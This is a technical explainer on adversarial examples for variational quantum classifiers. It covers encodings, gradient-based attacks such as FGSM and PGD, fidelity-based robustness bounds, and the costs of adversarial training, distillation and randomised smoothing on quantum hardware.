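# Adversarial training, defensive distillation and randomised smoothing for quantum classifiers

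## Quantum classifiers, adversarial examples and the three classical defences

A quantum classifier is a program for a quantum computer that sorts data into classes, such as handwritten digits or phases of a magnetic material. In the most common design, the variational quantum classifier (called QVC, VQC or QNN in some papers), the program is a circuit of gates with adjustable angles. An ordinary computer tunes the angles on labelled examples until the measured output of the circuit gives the right label most of the time. This procedure resembles the training of a neural network, and the resulting classifier has a similar weakness. Someone who knows the circuit can change the label by altering an input so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers in classical deep learning have worked for more than a decade on defences against such alterations. Adversarial training, defensive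 distillation and randomised smoothing are among the best known, but they were designed for neural networks and may not work on quantum circuits.

### Qubits, gates and shots

A qubit, the unit of information in a quantum computer, has a state

$$|\psi\rangle=\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle,\qquad |\alpha|^2+|\beta|^2=1,$$

where the complex numbers α and β are its amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the superposition. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n bits, so eight qubits have 256. Gates change the amplitudes reversibly and keep the total probability at 1. A rotation gate turns the state of one qubit by a chosen angle. A CNOT gate flips one qubit when another is 1, and it can leave the two entangled, in a joint state that no separate description of each qubit captures.

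A shot is one run of the circuit with one measurement. It returns bits, so estimating the probability of an outcome means repeating the run and counting how often the outcome occurs. With S shots, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1−p)/S), which is at most 0.016 for 1,000 shots. Hardware errors add to this sampling error. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) gives typical qubit error rates between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻¹³ or less for classical machines.

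### From an image to a label

Most later work refers back to the classifier from Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its simplest version tells the digits 1 and 9 apart in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers shrank each image from 28×28 to 16×16 pixels, or 256 numbers.

Those numbers first have to be encoded as a quantum state. Lu and colleagues used amplitude encoding, in which they scaled the list of pixel values to length 1 and used the 256 results as the amplitudes of an eight-qubit state. This saves qubits but requires many gates, since the depth of the circuit that prepares such a state generally grows linearly with the number of values. Angle encoding instead uses each value as the rotation angle of its own qubit. The resulting state is easy to prepare, but a 256-pixel image needs 256 qubits, which makes training much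 harder to simulate. *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning* (Wendlinger and Tscharke, 2024), a worked example for the PennyLane software, uses an intermediate design that feeds 256 pixels into eight qubits by spreading them over 32 layers of rotations. The circuit uses every pixel three times, each time multiplying it by a trainable weight and adding a trainable offset.

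The trainable layers follow the encoding. The circuit of Lu and colleagues has a ninth qubit for the answer. Each layer entangles the qubits with a series of CNOT gates, then applies three rotations to every qubit. Ten layers therefore have 9 × 3 × 10 = 270 trainable angles.

The readout measures only the ninth qubit. The share of shots that give 0 estimates the probability of the first class, the share that give 1 estimates that of the second, and the larger share decides the label. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single image is −log p, where p is the probability that the circuit assigns to the correct class. The loss is near zero for a confident correct answer (0.02 at p = 0.98), 0.69 for an even guess (p = 0.5), and large for a confident wrong answer. A classical optimiser called Adam changes the angles to lower the average loss over a batch of 256 images, then repeats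 this with further batches. The trained circuit labelled about 98% of the test images correctly. A deeper, forty-layer circuit trained to distinguish four digits reached 91.6%.

### How the optimiser gets its gradient

Adam needs the slope of the loss with respect to every angle. Neural networks get theirs from backpropagation, which stores and reuses intermediate results. As Schuld, Bergholm and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware*, pointed out, a quantum circuit does not allow this, because measuring an intermediate state disturbs the rest of the computation. What one can do instead is run the same circuit with one angle changed. Write ⟨M⟩ for the expectation value of a measured quantity M, that is, its average over unlimited shots. For the angle θⱼ of a single-qubit rotation, the parameter-shift rule states

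$$\frac{\partial\langle M\rangle}{\partial\theta_j}=\frac12\left[\langle M\rangle\!\left(\theta_j+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)-\langle M\rangle\!\left(\theta_j-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)\right].$$

The rule gives the exact slope using a quarter-turn shift, whereas a finite-difference approximation uses a small one. The larger shift helps on noisy machines, where noise can hide the difference between two nearly equal estimates. The rule covers any gate e^(−iμG) whose generator G has two distinct eigenvalues ±r; the slope is then r[f(μ+s) − f(μ−s)] with s = π/(4r). Gates with more eigenvalues generally need an extra qubit and a different circuit. With a finite number of shots, the rule gives only an estimate of the slope.

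The rule holds for expectation values. The probability of an outcome is one of these, but its logarithm is not, so the gradient of a cross-entropy loss takes a second step, the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}=-\frac1p\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

Lu and colleagues print the shift rule with the loss in place of ⟨M⟩, which is wrong for the loss they use. A one-qubit classifier, invented here for illustration, shows the size of the error. It encodes a number x by rotating the qubit away from |0⟩ by x, rotates it further by a trainable θ, and chooses class 0 if the probability of measuring 0, p = cos²((x+θ)/2), exceeds one half. For x = 0.5, θ = 0.3 and a true label of class 0, p is 0.848 and the slope of the loss is 0.423. Applying the shift rule to p and then using the chain rule gives the same slope, but applying the shift rule directly to the loss gives 0.902,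 more than double. The error may not have affected the published accuracies, because Lu and colleagues used a simulator with automatic differentiation, but anyone who uses the printed formula on hardware will get wrong gradients.

The shift rule also requires many circuit evaluations. It uses two circuits for each of 270 angles, which makes 540 per image and 138,240 for a batch of 256 images. At 1,000 shots per circuit, one training step would take about 138 million shots.

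Overhead like this is one reason quantum classifiers are still research models. Researchers have tested them on small images and other small data sets, mostly in simulation, which an ordinary computer can easily handle for eight or nine qubits. Most robustness figures for quantum classifiers therefore come from simulated circuits with a handful of qubits. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks and defences, singles out one experiment, by Ren and colleagues, that trained and attacked such classifiers on a real quantum processor. Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) still describe the advantages of quantum machine learning as highly dependent on context.

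### Adversarial examples

Training holds the data fixed and searches for angles that make the loss small. An attacker does the reverse, holding the trained angles Θ* fixed and searching near an input x for a change δ that makes the loss large:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L\big(h(x+\delta;\Theta^*),\,y\big).$$

Here h is the classifier, y is the correct label, and Δ is the set of changes that count as small. A common choice of Δ lets each pixel change by at most ε. If the solution δ changes the predicted label, x + δ is an adversarial example. This attack is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and minimises the loss for it. Lu and colleagues also state the problem directly for quantum states. In their version, the attacker looks for an operation close to the identity, which changes the state only slightly, and applies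 it before the classifier acts.

The simplest way to attack the maximisation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

$$x^*=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

The attack moves each component by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the toy classifier, with θ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the probability of the correct class for an input x = 1.2 falls from 0.535 to 0.485, so its label flips. For x = 0.5, the probability falls only from 0.848 to 0.811, and the label stays the same. When the input is a single number, the attacker can flip the labels only of inputs that are already close to the boundary between the classes. An image gives the attacker far more room because, to first order, the step raises the loss by ε times the sum of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all 256 components, which can be large even when each term is small.

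The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat the step with a smaller size α and pull the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big[x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big].$$

For a limit of ε per pixel, the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. BIM starts from the unaltered input, while PGD usually starts from a random point near it. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts why PGD became the standard test. Madry and colleagues ran it from many random starting points, found that the runs ended in similar local maxima, and argued that no attack relying only on gradients should do much better. Some papers on quantum classifiers use a different form of the method. In Lu and colleagues' version of BIM, the projection only restores the state vector's length to 1, so only the size and number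 of steps limit the change.

Undefended circuits do badly against these attacks. One FGSM step of 0.03 cut the accuracy of Lu and colleagues' ten-layer classifier from 98% to zero. In Wendlinger and Tscharke's four-class example, ten PGD steps with a limit of 0.1 cut accuracy to about 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Random noise does much less harm. When Lu and colleagues applied depolarising noise to the input qubits, accuracy fell only gradually, roughly in proportion to its strength.

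Whether quantum classifiers are more fragile than neural networks is disputed. The argument that they are is based on geometry. In a space of very many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to any boundary that divides the space in half. West and colleagues report that, for a state drawn at random from all n-qubit states, the distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks as 2⁻ⁿ. But encoded images are not random states, and for angle encoding the same review gives a distance that shrinks only as 1/√n. At twenty qubits, ignoring constants, the two distances are about one millionth and 0.2. The encoding therefore matters a great deal, and the result for random states is a poor guide to the fragility of a digit classifier.

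### What the attacker knows

FGSM, BIM and PGD all need the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A white-box attacker, who knows the circuit and its trained angles, can routinely compute this gradient on a simulator. On hardware, the attacker of an angle-encoded classifier can use the parameter-shift rule, because the inputs are themselves gate angles. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the main reason to study white-box attackers is to test a system against the worst case. The taxonomy also includes adaptive attackers in this group, who know which defence is in place and design the attack around it.

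Black-box attackers, who lack this knowledge, can use a transfer attack. They train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it, and send those to the target. The substitute need not be quantum. Lu and colleagues computed adversarial examples on two classical neural networks, and a fair share of these examples also fooled the quantum classifier.

Alternatively, the attacker can query the target. If it returns class probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how these change with the input, as in zeroth-order optimisation. If it returns only labels, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two classes. NIST reports that recent techniques typically succeed against classical models with fewer than 1,000 queries. A quantum classifier estimates its probabilities from shots, so its outputs have sampling noise, and an attacker needs more repetitions to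 estimate the gradient precisely.

### Three defences from classical deep learning

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data and computes new ones as the model changes, so the optimiser minimises a loss that a simulated attacker is maximising. It is the usual empirical defence for classical networks. NIST lists it among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) credits it with the strongest empirical robustness. However, it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and generating the attacks slows training. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, Madry and colleagues used between 7 and 100 attack steps in their PGD experiments and enlarged their networks tenfold. Adversarial training also gives no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried.

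Defensive distillation trains two networks. The first learns the task at a high temperature, meaning that it divides its class scores by a large number before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The second learns to reproduce those softened probabilities at the same temperature, which is set back to 1 when the network is used. Its outputs are then so confident that the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, so a simple gradient attack can't use it to find adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, and a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner found them. NIST records that attack as effective against distillation and leaves distillation off its list of resilient defences.

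Randomised smoothing changes how a trained model is used. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem provides a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. Size here means the overall length of the perturbation (its ℓ₂ norm). *Contract And Conquer* counts the method and its variants as the state of the art in worst-case guarantees. According to NIST, however, the method typically certifies only some of the test inputs and lowers accuracy. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls provable defences, including smoothing, often impractical because of the computation they require. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that certificates tend to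 be conservative, so the nearest adversarial example may lie well beyond the certified distance.

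## Defining the attack and measuring its size

A figure such as "90% accuracy under attack" means little unless the reader knows what the attacker changed and by how much. An attacker can edit the pixels before the quantum classifier's circuit encodes them or tamper with the encoded quantum state. Papers measure pixel edits in pixel values and state changes in fidelity or trace distance, and rarely convert between the two.

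### Where the change enters

*Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on both classical and quantum data. When the data are classical, the attacker edits them before encoding. The quantum classifier is then a function from classical inputs to labels, so any classical result that makes no assumption about the classifier applies unchanged. When the data are already quantum, such as states received over a quantum network, the attacker can alter the states themselves. Each shot uses up one copy of the state, so the attacker can also replace some copies and leave most alone. Replacing a fraction f of the copies changes the outcome probabilities by at most f.

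An attacker who can alter the quantum state directly has more freedom than one who can only edit pixels. Angle encoding always produces unentangled qubits, for example, but an attacker with access to the qubits can entangle them. Liao and colleagues call an attack in-distribution if the altered state must still encode a plausible input, and unconstrained if it can be any state. Their proposed defence against unconstrained attacks on angle-encoded data measures many copies of each qubit, finds the pixel values that best fit the measurements, and classifies the state those values encode. Its guarantee is weak. If the nearest in-distribution adversarial example is at a trace distance of 0.25, their formula for ten qubits rules out unconstrained ones only up to a distance of about 0.0016.

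Lu and colleagues attacked their amplitude-encoded digits in two ways. Their additive attack changes each of the 256 amplitudes separately. This is nearly the same as editing pixels, but their algorithm only renormalises the vector, so a black pixel's amplitude can become negative. Their functional attack applies one layer of small single-qubit rotations to the encoded state. It can reach far fewer states than the additive attack, but would be much easier to carry out in an experiment.

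### From pixel changes to state changes

For two pure states, fidelity F and trace distance T determine each other, since T = √(1−F). How much a given pixel change alters them depends on the encoding.

With amplitude encoding, only the direction of the pixel vector x matters. Suppose the attacker adds δ, and let r = ‖δ‖/‖x‖ be its relative Euclidean size, with r below 1. The tip of the new vector lies within a distance r‖x‖ of the tip of x, so the angle φ between the two vectors is largest when the new vector is tangent to that sphere, where sin φ = r. The fidelity is cos²φ, and therefore

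$$T=\sin\varphi\le r,\qquad F\ge 1-r^2 .$$

Brightening the whole image does not change the state. A change perpendicular to x gives T = r/√(1+r²), which is close to the limit when r is small.

Attackers usually limit the change in each component to ε. If n components each change by ε, the total change has length ε√n, which is 16ε for 256 amplitudes. A limit on normalised amplitudes is much looser than the same limit on pixels. Suppose an image has 50 fully bright pixels (value 1) and 206 black ones. Its length is about 7.1, so each bright pixel becomes an amplitude of 0.14. A limit of 0.03 per amplitude then allows every pixel to change by about a fifth of full brightness, which a person would see.

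With angle encoding in the form cos x|0⟩ + sin x|1⟩, shifting one input by δᵢ multiplies the fidelity by cos²δᵢ. The fidelities of separate qubits multiply, so

$$F=\prod_i\cos^2\delta_i,\qquad T\le\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

Shifting ten inputs by 0.1 each gives a fidelity of F = cos(0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.905 and a trace distance of T ≈ 0.31. Shifting 256 inputs by 0.1 each gives F ≈ 0.08, so the original and shifted states are almost perfectly distinguishable even though each input moved only slightly.

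Conventions differ enough to make comparisons between papers unreliable. A standard rotation gate encodes x as cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩, up to a phase, and the same ten shifts then give a fidelity of 0.975. Liao and colleagues encode a pixel u between 0 and 1 as cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩, which gives 0.78. They also measure distance in the trace norm, which is twice the trace distance. Some authors define fidelity as the overlap without squaring it.

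### Why a circuit cannot magnify a change

The trace distance is the largest difference in probability that any measurement can show between two states. A trained circuit followed by its readout is itself a measurement. So if p(ρ) is the probability of a class for input state ρ, then

$$|p(\rho)-p(\sigma)|\le T(\rho,\sigma)$$

for any two input states, whatever the depth of the circuit, the number of qubits or the trained angles. The slope of the output with respect to the input state is at most 1. A neural network has no such ceiling, because it can multiply its inputs by large weights.

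Quantum classifiers have adversarial examples because they assign labels by thresholding a probability. If the circuit gives the correct class a probability of 0.55, a trace distance of 0.05 may be enough to change the label, whereas at 0.98 the attacker needs at least 0.48. Liu and Wittek (2019) point out in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations* that a quantum device's real-valued output is stable, but the label isn't if that output is close to the threshold. A small perturbation can therefore change the label only when the margin is small.

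The bound also limits how large the margins can get. If two images from different classes have encoded states a distance T apart, a circuit that gives each its correct class with probability p must produce outputs that differ by 2p − 1, so p can't exceed (1+T)/2. Two digits with a fidelity of 0.5 have T = 0.71, which limits p to 0.85. Pixel values are never negative, so amplitude-encoded images that share bright pixels always overlap, and training can't raise this limit while the encoding stays fixed.

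The argument covers circuits that load the data once, at the start. The PennyLane example by Wendlinger and Tscharke reloads each pixel with a trainable weight w. If a pixel changes by δ, each use of it can add up to |wδ|/2 to the distance between the final states. Training can increase the weights, so the circuit's output can change as steeply with its pixels as a neural network's.

### When the label cannot flip

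Pure states allow a slightly stronger statement. Suppose a two-class circuit gives the correct class probability p on the clean state and q on the altered one. Split each state into the part that produces the correct outcome and the part that produces the wrong one. These parts have lengths √p and √(1−p) for the clean state, and √q and √(1−q) for the altered one. The overlap of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so

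$$\sqrt F\le\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} .$$

The label flips only if q falls to one half or below. For p above one half, the right-hand side is then largest at q = ½. Squaring it shows that the label cannot flip while

$$F>\tfrac12+\sqrt{p(1-p)} .$$

Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived this condition in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* by treating the classifier as a test for distinguishing the clean state from the altered one. If even the best possible test does this badly, the classifier must give both states the same label. They also proved that the condition is tight for two classes, meaning that whenever it fails, some classifier with the same p on the clean input gives the altered state a different label. The trained circuit may not be that classifier, so a state outside the limit might not be adversarial.

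The table lists the limits for several values of p. Its last column applies to 256 amplitudes and uses T ≤ 16ε.

| Probability of correct class | Label safe if fidelity exceeds | Label safe if trace distance is below | Limit from the slope argument alone | Safe change per amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.990 | 0.101 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.958 | 0.204 | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.316 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
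| 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.447 | 0.40 | 0.028 |
| 0.98 | 0.640 | 0.600 | 0.48 | 0.037 |

Weber and colleagues give a one-qubit example just outside the limit. The clean state is |0⟩, p is 0.9, and the altered state has a fidelity of 0.75 with |0⟩, below the limit of 0.8. The probability of the correct class can then fall as low as 0.44.

Noise produces mixed states. The fidelity limit still holds for them under the general definition of fidelity, but the trace-distance limit in the third column does not, so a defender should use the slope argument instead. On hardware, p has to be estimated from shots. If 1,000 shots give 0.90, a one-sided 95% lower limit for p is about 0.88, so the fidelity has to stay above 0.82 rather than 0.80. Certificates that rely on noise in the circuit need other formulas.

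With more than two classes the runner-up matters too. If the top class has probability p and the runner-up s, the condition of Weber and colleagues simplifies to

$$F>\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{ps}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-s)}\right).$$

Whether this is tight when p + s is below 1 was an open question when they wrote.

### White-box attacks on undefended circuits

The standard results come from Lu and colleagues, who ran FGSM and BIM against simulated circuits with full knowledge of them. The circuits classified handwritten digits and sorted simulated images of cold atoms into topological and ordinary phases. Clean accuracy was around 90% on the atom images, slightly lower than on the digits.

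| Task | Attack (steps, size) | Average fidelity | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 9 | BIM (3, 0.1) | 0.923 | 15.6% |
| Digits 1 and 9 | FGSM (1, 0.03) | 0.901 | 0% |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | BIM (3, 0.1) | 0.943 | 23.7% |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | FGSM (1, 0.05) | 0.528 | 0% |
| Topological phases | BIM (3, 0.01) | 0.988 | 31.6% |
| Topological phases | FGSM (1, 0.03) | 0.952 | 6.3% |

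Attacks also worked on inherently quantum data. Ten BIM steps reduced a classifier's accuracy on magnetic ground states from about 98% to zero. In targeted attacks on the four-digit task, the attacker could push every image towards any chosen digit while the average fidelity stayed above 0.85.

The margins explain much of this. In Lu and colleagues' training plots, the loss axis starts at 0.3 for two digits and at 0.9 for four. Since the loss is −log p, the typical probability of the correct class was apparently no higher than about 0.74 for two digits and 0.41 for four. One image of a 1 in their targeted attack also starts at 0.41. A circuit can label 98% of its images correctly with probabilities like these, but at p = 0.74 the label is safe only above a fidelity of 0.94. At p = 0.41, if the other three digits share the remaining probability equally, the fidelity must exceed 0.986 for the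 label to be safe.

Functional attacks were less effective than additive attacks on the two-digit task. After six BIM steps with single-qubit rotations, the classifier's accuracy was still about 14%, even though average fidelity had dropped to 0.2. The additive attack reduced accuracy to zero in five steps, with average fidelity still above 0.73.

In 256 dimensions, random noise can be expected to do much less harm than an attack, as it did in their test with depolarising noise. To first order, only the component of a change along the gradient alters the output, and for a change in a random direction that component is typically one sixteenth of the change's total size.

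### Figures that do not fit

The best-known illustration in the paper by Lu and colleagues shows four digits before and after a BIM attack. The classifier labelled the clean images correctly with more than 78% confidence and the altered ones wrongly with 73%, and the stated average fidelity is 0.916. These numbers can't all describe the same images. If the correct class starts with probability p = 0.78, the label cannot flip at a fidelity above 0.914, so 0.916 is too high for even the narrowest misclassification. Reducing that probability to 0.27 would require a fidelity of at most 0.74, by the overlap inequality. The average may come from a larger set of images, or one of the figures may be wrong.

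A second problem is that some of the reported fidelities look like unsquared overlaps, although Lu and colleagues define fidelity as the squared overlap. An FGSM step of 0.03 on 256 amplitudes has length 0.48. Because the step changes the black background as well as the digit, it should be nearly perpendicular to the image, which would give an overlap of 0.90 and a fidelity of 0.81. The table lists 0.901, and four targeted runs with the same step size gave values between 0.899 and 0.902. Squaring would not resolve the discrepancy for the four example digits, because 0.916 squared is 0.84, still well above 0.74.

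Other entries fit neither reading. A step of 0.05 should give 0.78, or 0.61 when squared, but the table has 0.528. A single BIM step of 0.1 on every amplitude would be 1.6 times as long as the image vector, which is hard to reconcile with a fidelity of 0.923. The algorithm divides the total size by the number of steps, but even a third of 0.1 would reduce the overlap to about 0.88 after one step. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the main finding that undefended circuits fail under small changes, but anyone comparing a new defence with these results should rerun the attacks and recompute the fidelities.

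### Does vulnerability grow with the number of qubits?

Liu and Wittek argued that it must, for any classifier. Their argument rests on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces already described, an effect called the concentration of measure. They draw the input at random from all states of dimension d = 2ⁿ by applying a random unitary operation to a fixed state. Let μ be the share of such inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the attacker may change the unitary by up to ε (in Hilbert–Schmidt distance, the square root of the summed squared differences of the matrix entries), then keeping the share of inputs with an error in reach at or below R requires

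$$\epsilon^2<\frac4d\,\ln\frac{2}{\mu(1-R)} .$$

The formula has no term for the circuit or its training. With an error rate of 2% and R = ½, the limit on ε falls from 0.29 for eight qubits to 0.0045 for twenty.

Liu and Wittek then considered a user who obtains the states from an untrusted supplier and checks their fidelity. They estimated that detecting such small changes would take at least order d⁴ copies, enough to cancel an exponential quantum speed-up.

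One step in deriving that number is wrong. It converts the distance between unitaries into a fidelity between states using an inequality that requires the squared distance to be at least 2d(1−F), where F is the unsquared overlap. A unitary that swaps two basis states and leaves the rest unchanged is a counterexample, because its squared distance from the identity is 4, while the inequality requires at least 2d. A correct conversion puts the nearest error at a trace distance of order 1/√d, not 1/d, and the same reasoning about checks then gives d² copies instead of d⁴.

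The slope bound confirms the correction. For a random state of twenty qubits, the probability of reading 0 on one qubit typically differs from one half by about 0.0005, so a change of one millionth (1/d) could hardly ever flip the label. West and colleagues repeat the 2⁻ⁿ scaling, and Liao and colleagues also derive it for random states, but it should therefore be 2^(−n/2), which is about one thousandth at twenty qubits. The change needed still shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, so the qualitative argument holds for random states.

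Liao and colleagues replied that people don't use classifiers on random states in practice. Encoded images form a vanishingly small part of the space, so a statement about nearly all states need not hold for any of them. Their example is a classifier with a third label for everything that isn't a 0 or a 1. That third class fills the whole space except for a set of measure zero, so the theorem gives no limit.

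Realistic data can instead be modelled not as random states but as the output of a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into an image. Concentration of measure still applies to the Gaussian numbers, so many samples lie near a class boundary. The distance between the resulting quantum states depends on the generator and the encoding. For angle encoding and a generator whose output changes at a bounded rate, the upper limit on robustness falls only as 1/√n.

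That rate depends on how one measures the change to an image. Liao and colleagues hold the total change across all pixels fixed as the number of pixels grows. In the cos x encoding, a total shift of 1 gives a trace distance of 0.31 when spread over 10 inputs and 0.10 when spread over 100. If each input instead shifts by 0.1, the distance rises from 0.31 for 10 inputs to 0.80 for 100. So whether the states get closer together as images grow depends on the data, specifically on whether nearby images of different classes differ by a fixed total or by a fixed amount per pixel.

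Their result also gives no assurance that a classifier is robust, because it is only an upper limit. They expect real classifiers to fall short of this limit, as some classical networks fall one or two orders of magnitude short of a similar one. The result does counter the claim that quantum classifiers must become exponentially fragile on real data. The slope bound also counters this claim, since a circuit that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 keeps its label up to a trace distance of 0.4 at any number of qubits. It is still unknown whether training can keep probabilities that high in larger circuits.

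## How to train a quantum classifier on adversarial examples

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause near them. For N inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the problem is

$$\min_\Theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L\big(h(x_i+\delta;\Theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. Lu and colleagues applied this min-max problem to quantum classifiers, replacing δ with an operation on the encoded state. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (Catak, Seo and Cali, 2025) formulates it with a limit on the trace distance between the clean and altered states. Whether the attack changes the classical input or the quantum state matters, because the two kinds of change did not harm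 the classifier equally in tests by Catak and colleagues.

### The procedure

1. Train the classifier on clean data until its accuracy levels off.
2. Draw a batch of labelled inputs. Hold the trainable angles fixed and attack every input with BIM or PGD.
3. Give each altered input the label of its original, and put both into the batch.
4. Hold the altered inputs fixed and change the angles by one gradient step on the average loss of the mixed batch.
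5. Return to step 2 with the new angles. Stop when accuracy under attack on held-out data no longer rises.

Lu and colleagues skipped the first step and started from random angles. Clean accuracy oscillated, and accuracy under attack stayed at zero early in training because a circuit that has learned nothing is trivial to fool.

Step 4 treats the altered inputs as constants although they depend on the angles. Danskin's theorem justifies this because it shows that the slope of a maximum equals the slope of the loss at the point where the maximum occurs, provided that point is unique. A real attack finds only an approximate maximum, and with a weak attack the optimiser solves a different, easier problem.

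The one-qubit classifier from the first section chooses class 0 when x + θ is below π/2. In this example of one round of adversarial training, θ starts at 0.3, and the training input is x = 1.2, of class 0, which the attack can change by at most 0.1. The attack moves the input to 1.3, where the correct class has a probability of only 0.485. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is 0.932 at the clean input and 1.030 at the altered one, an average of 0.981. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step using this average lowers θ to 0.202. The correct class now has a probability of 0.534 at the altered input, so the attack fails.

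The update also moves the boundary between the classes from x = 1.271 to 1.369. A class-1 input at 1.45 would then lie 0.081 from the boundary, within the attacker's reach. Training on both inputs converges to θ = 0.246, which puts the boundary halfway between them and protects both. With an attack limit of 0.13, no θ could protect both, because the inputs are 0.25 apart, less than twice the limit.

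Ordinary training on the same pair ends at the same θ, so adversarial training doesn't improve the result in this example. It can help more with images, which have hundreds of inputs, because it can reduce the influence of pixels whose small changes add up to a large change in the output.

### When no attack is necessary

For one kind of attacker, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Suppose the attacker can reach every pure state within a trace distance T of the clean one, and the circuit reads out one of the encoded qubits. Let p be the clean probability of the correct class in a two-class problem, and let sin φ = T. The best attack turns the state by φ from the part that gives the correct outcome straight towards the part that gives the wrong one. The probability of the correct class falls to

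$$q=\big(\sqrt p\,\cos\varphi-\sqrt{1-p}\,\sin\varphi\big)^2,$$

or to zero if p is below T². The overlap inequality from the previous section rules out anything lower. At T = 0.3, a probability of 0.8 falls to 0.52, and 0.6 falls to 0.30. A defender can therefore train on −log q (for inputs with p above T²) without running any attack.

The formula depends on the circuit only through p. Against such an attacker, adversarial training only gives more weight to inputs with a low clean probability, and the circuit can become more robust only by raising those probabilities. Adversarial training can help more when the attacker has less freedom, for instance when the attacker can only edit pixels, or cannot reach a separate readout qubit, as in the circuit of Lu and colleagues. The same change to the input may then harm one circuit and leave another unaffected, and training can favour the second.

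### One batch of examples or a fresh one every time

A variant that needs less computation attacks the trained model once, adds the resulting examples to the training set and retrains. Retraining moves the decision boundary, so the stored examples, which were near the old boundary, may miss weak points in the new one. Lu and colleagues instead generated new examples in every epoch, which multiplies the computation needed for the attack by the number of epochs. Refreshing the examples every few epochs is a compromise. The stored set is out of date once the loss on it is clearly lower than the loss on fresh examples with perturbations of the same size.

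Poor choices for the other settings also cause recognisable failures. The starting values in the table are rules of thumb, since nobody has established the best ones for quantum classifiers.

| Setting | Where to start | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | PGD from a random start, applied where the expected attacker would act | Accuracy holds under the training attack but collapses under another of the same size |
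| Size limit ε | Less than half the distance between the closest inputs of different classes | Too small: accuracy collapses just above ε. Too large: clean accuracy drops, and a two-class loss stays near 0.69, the value for guessing |
| Steps | Seven steps of about ε/3 | Accuracy drops when the test attack takes more steps |
| Adversarial share of the batch | One half | Too low: accuracy under attack lags even on training data. Too high: clean accuracy falls with no gain under attack |

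If the number of steps times the step size is less than ε, the attack cannot reach the edge of the permitted region, so ε overstates the size of the perturbations used in training. Lu and colleagues used three steps of 0.05 with no separate limit on the total change, so nobody can say precisely which ε their training covered.

Theoretical results support training against an attacker at least as strong as the one expected in use. Georgiou, Jose and Simeone (2024), in *Adversarial Quantum Machine Learning*, studied classifiers that face one attacker during training and another in use. If the training attacker can reach every state that the later one can, the gap between test loss and training loss is no larger than it would be with the stronger attacker in both roles. If the training attacker is weaker, the gap can grow by a term that more data does not remove. For two attackers with trace-norm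 limits ε and ε′, that term is at most ε + ε′. These results cover only the gap, and a very strong training attacker raises the training loss, so a classifier can have a small gap and still be useless.

### The cost on hardware

On a quantum processor, the parameter-shift rule gives the gradients for both the training update and the attack. For a circuit with 60 trainable angles and ten angle-encoded inputs, each used once, the update needs 2 × 60 = 120 circuits per sample. The inputs are also gate angles, so each attack step needs 2 × 10 = 20 circuits, or 140 for seven steps. Every circuit runs for the full number of shots.

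| Training on one sample | Circuits | Shots at 1,000 per circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version only | 120 | 120,000 |
| Adversarial version only | 140 + 120 = 260 | 260,000 |
| Both versions | 120 + 140 + 120 = 380 | 380,000 |

Each update also needs one circuit to estimate p for the chain rule. The attack doesn't need this circuit because it uses only the sign of the slope, which dividing by a positive p doesn't change.

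The small hardware trial in *Quantum Adversarial Learning for Kernel Methods* (Montalbano and Banchi, 2024) took roughly eight minutes to run about 554,000 shots on an IBM processor, or about 1,150 per second. At that rate, 200 updates with batches of 64 would take about 15 days of processor time on clean data and 49 days on the mixture.

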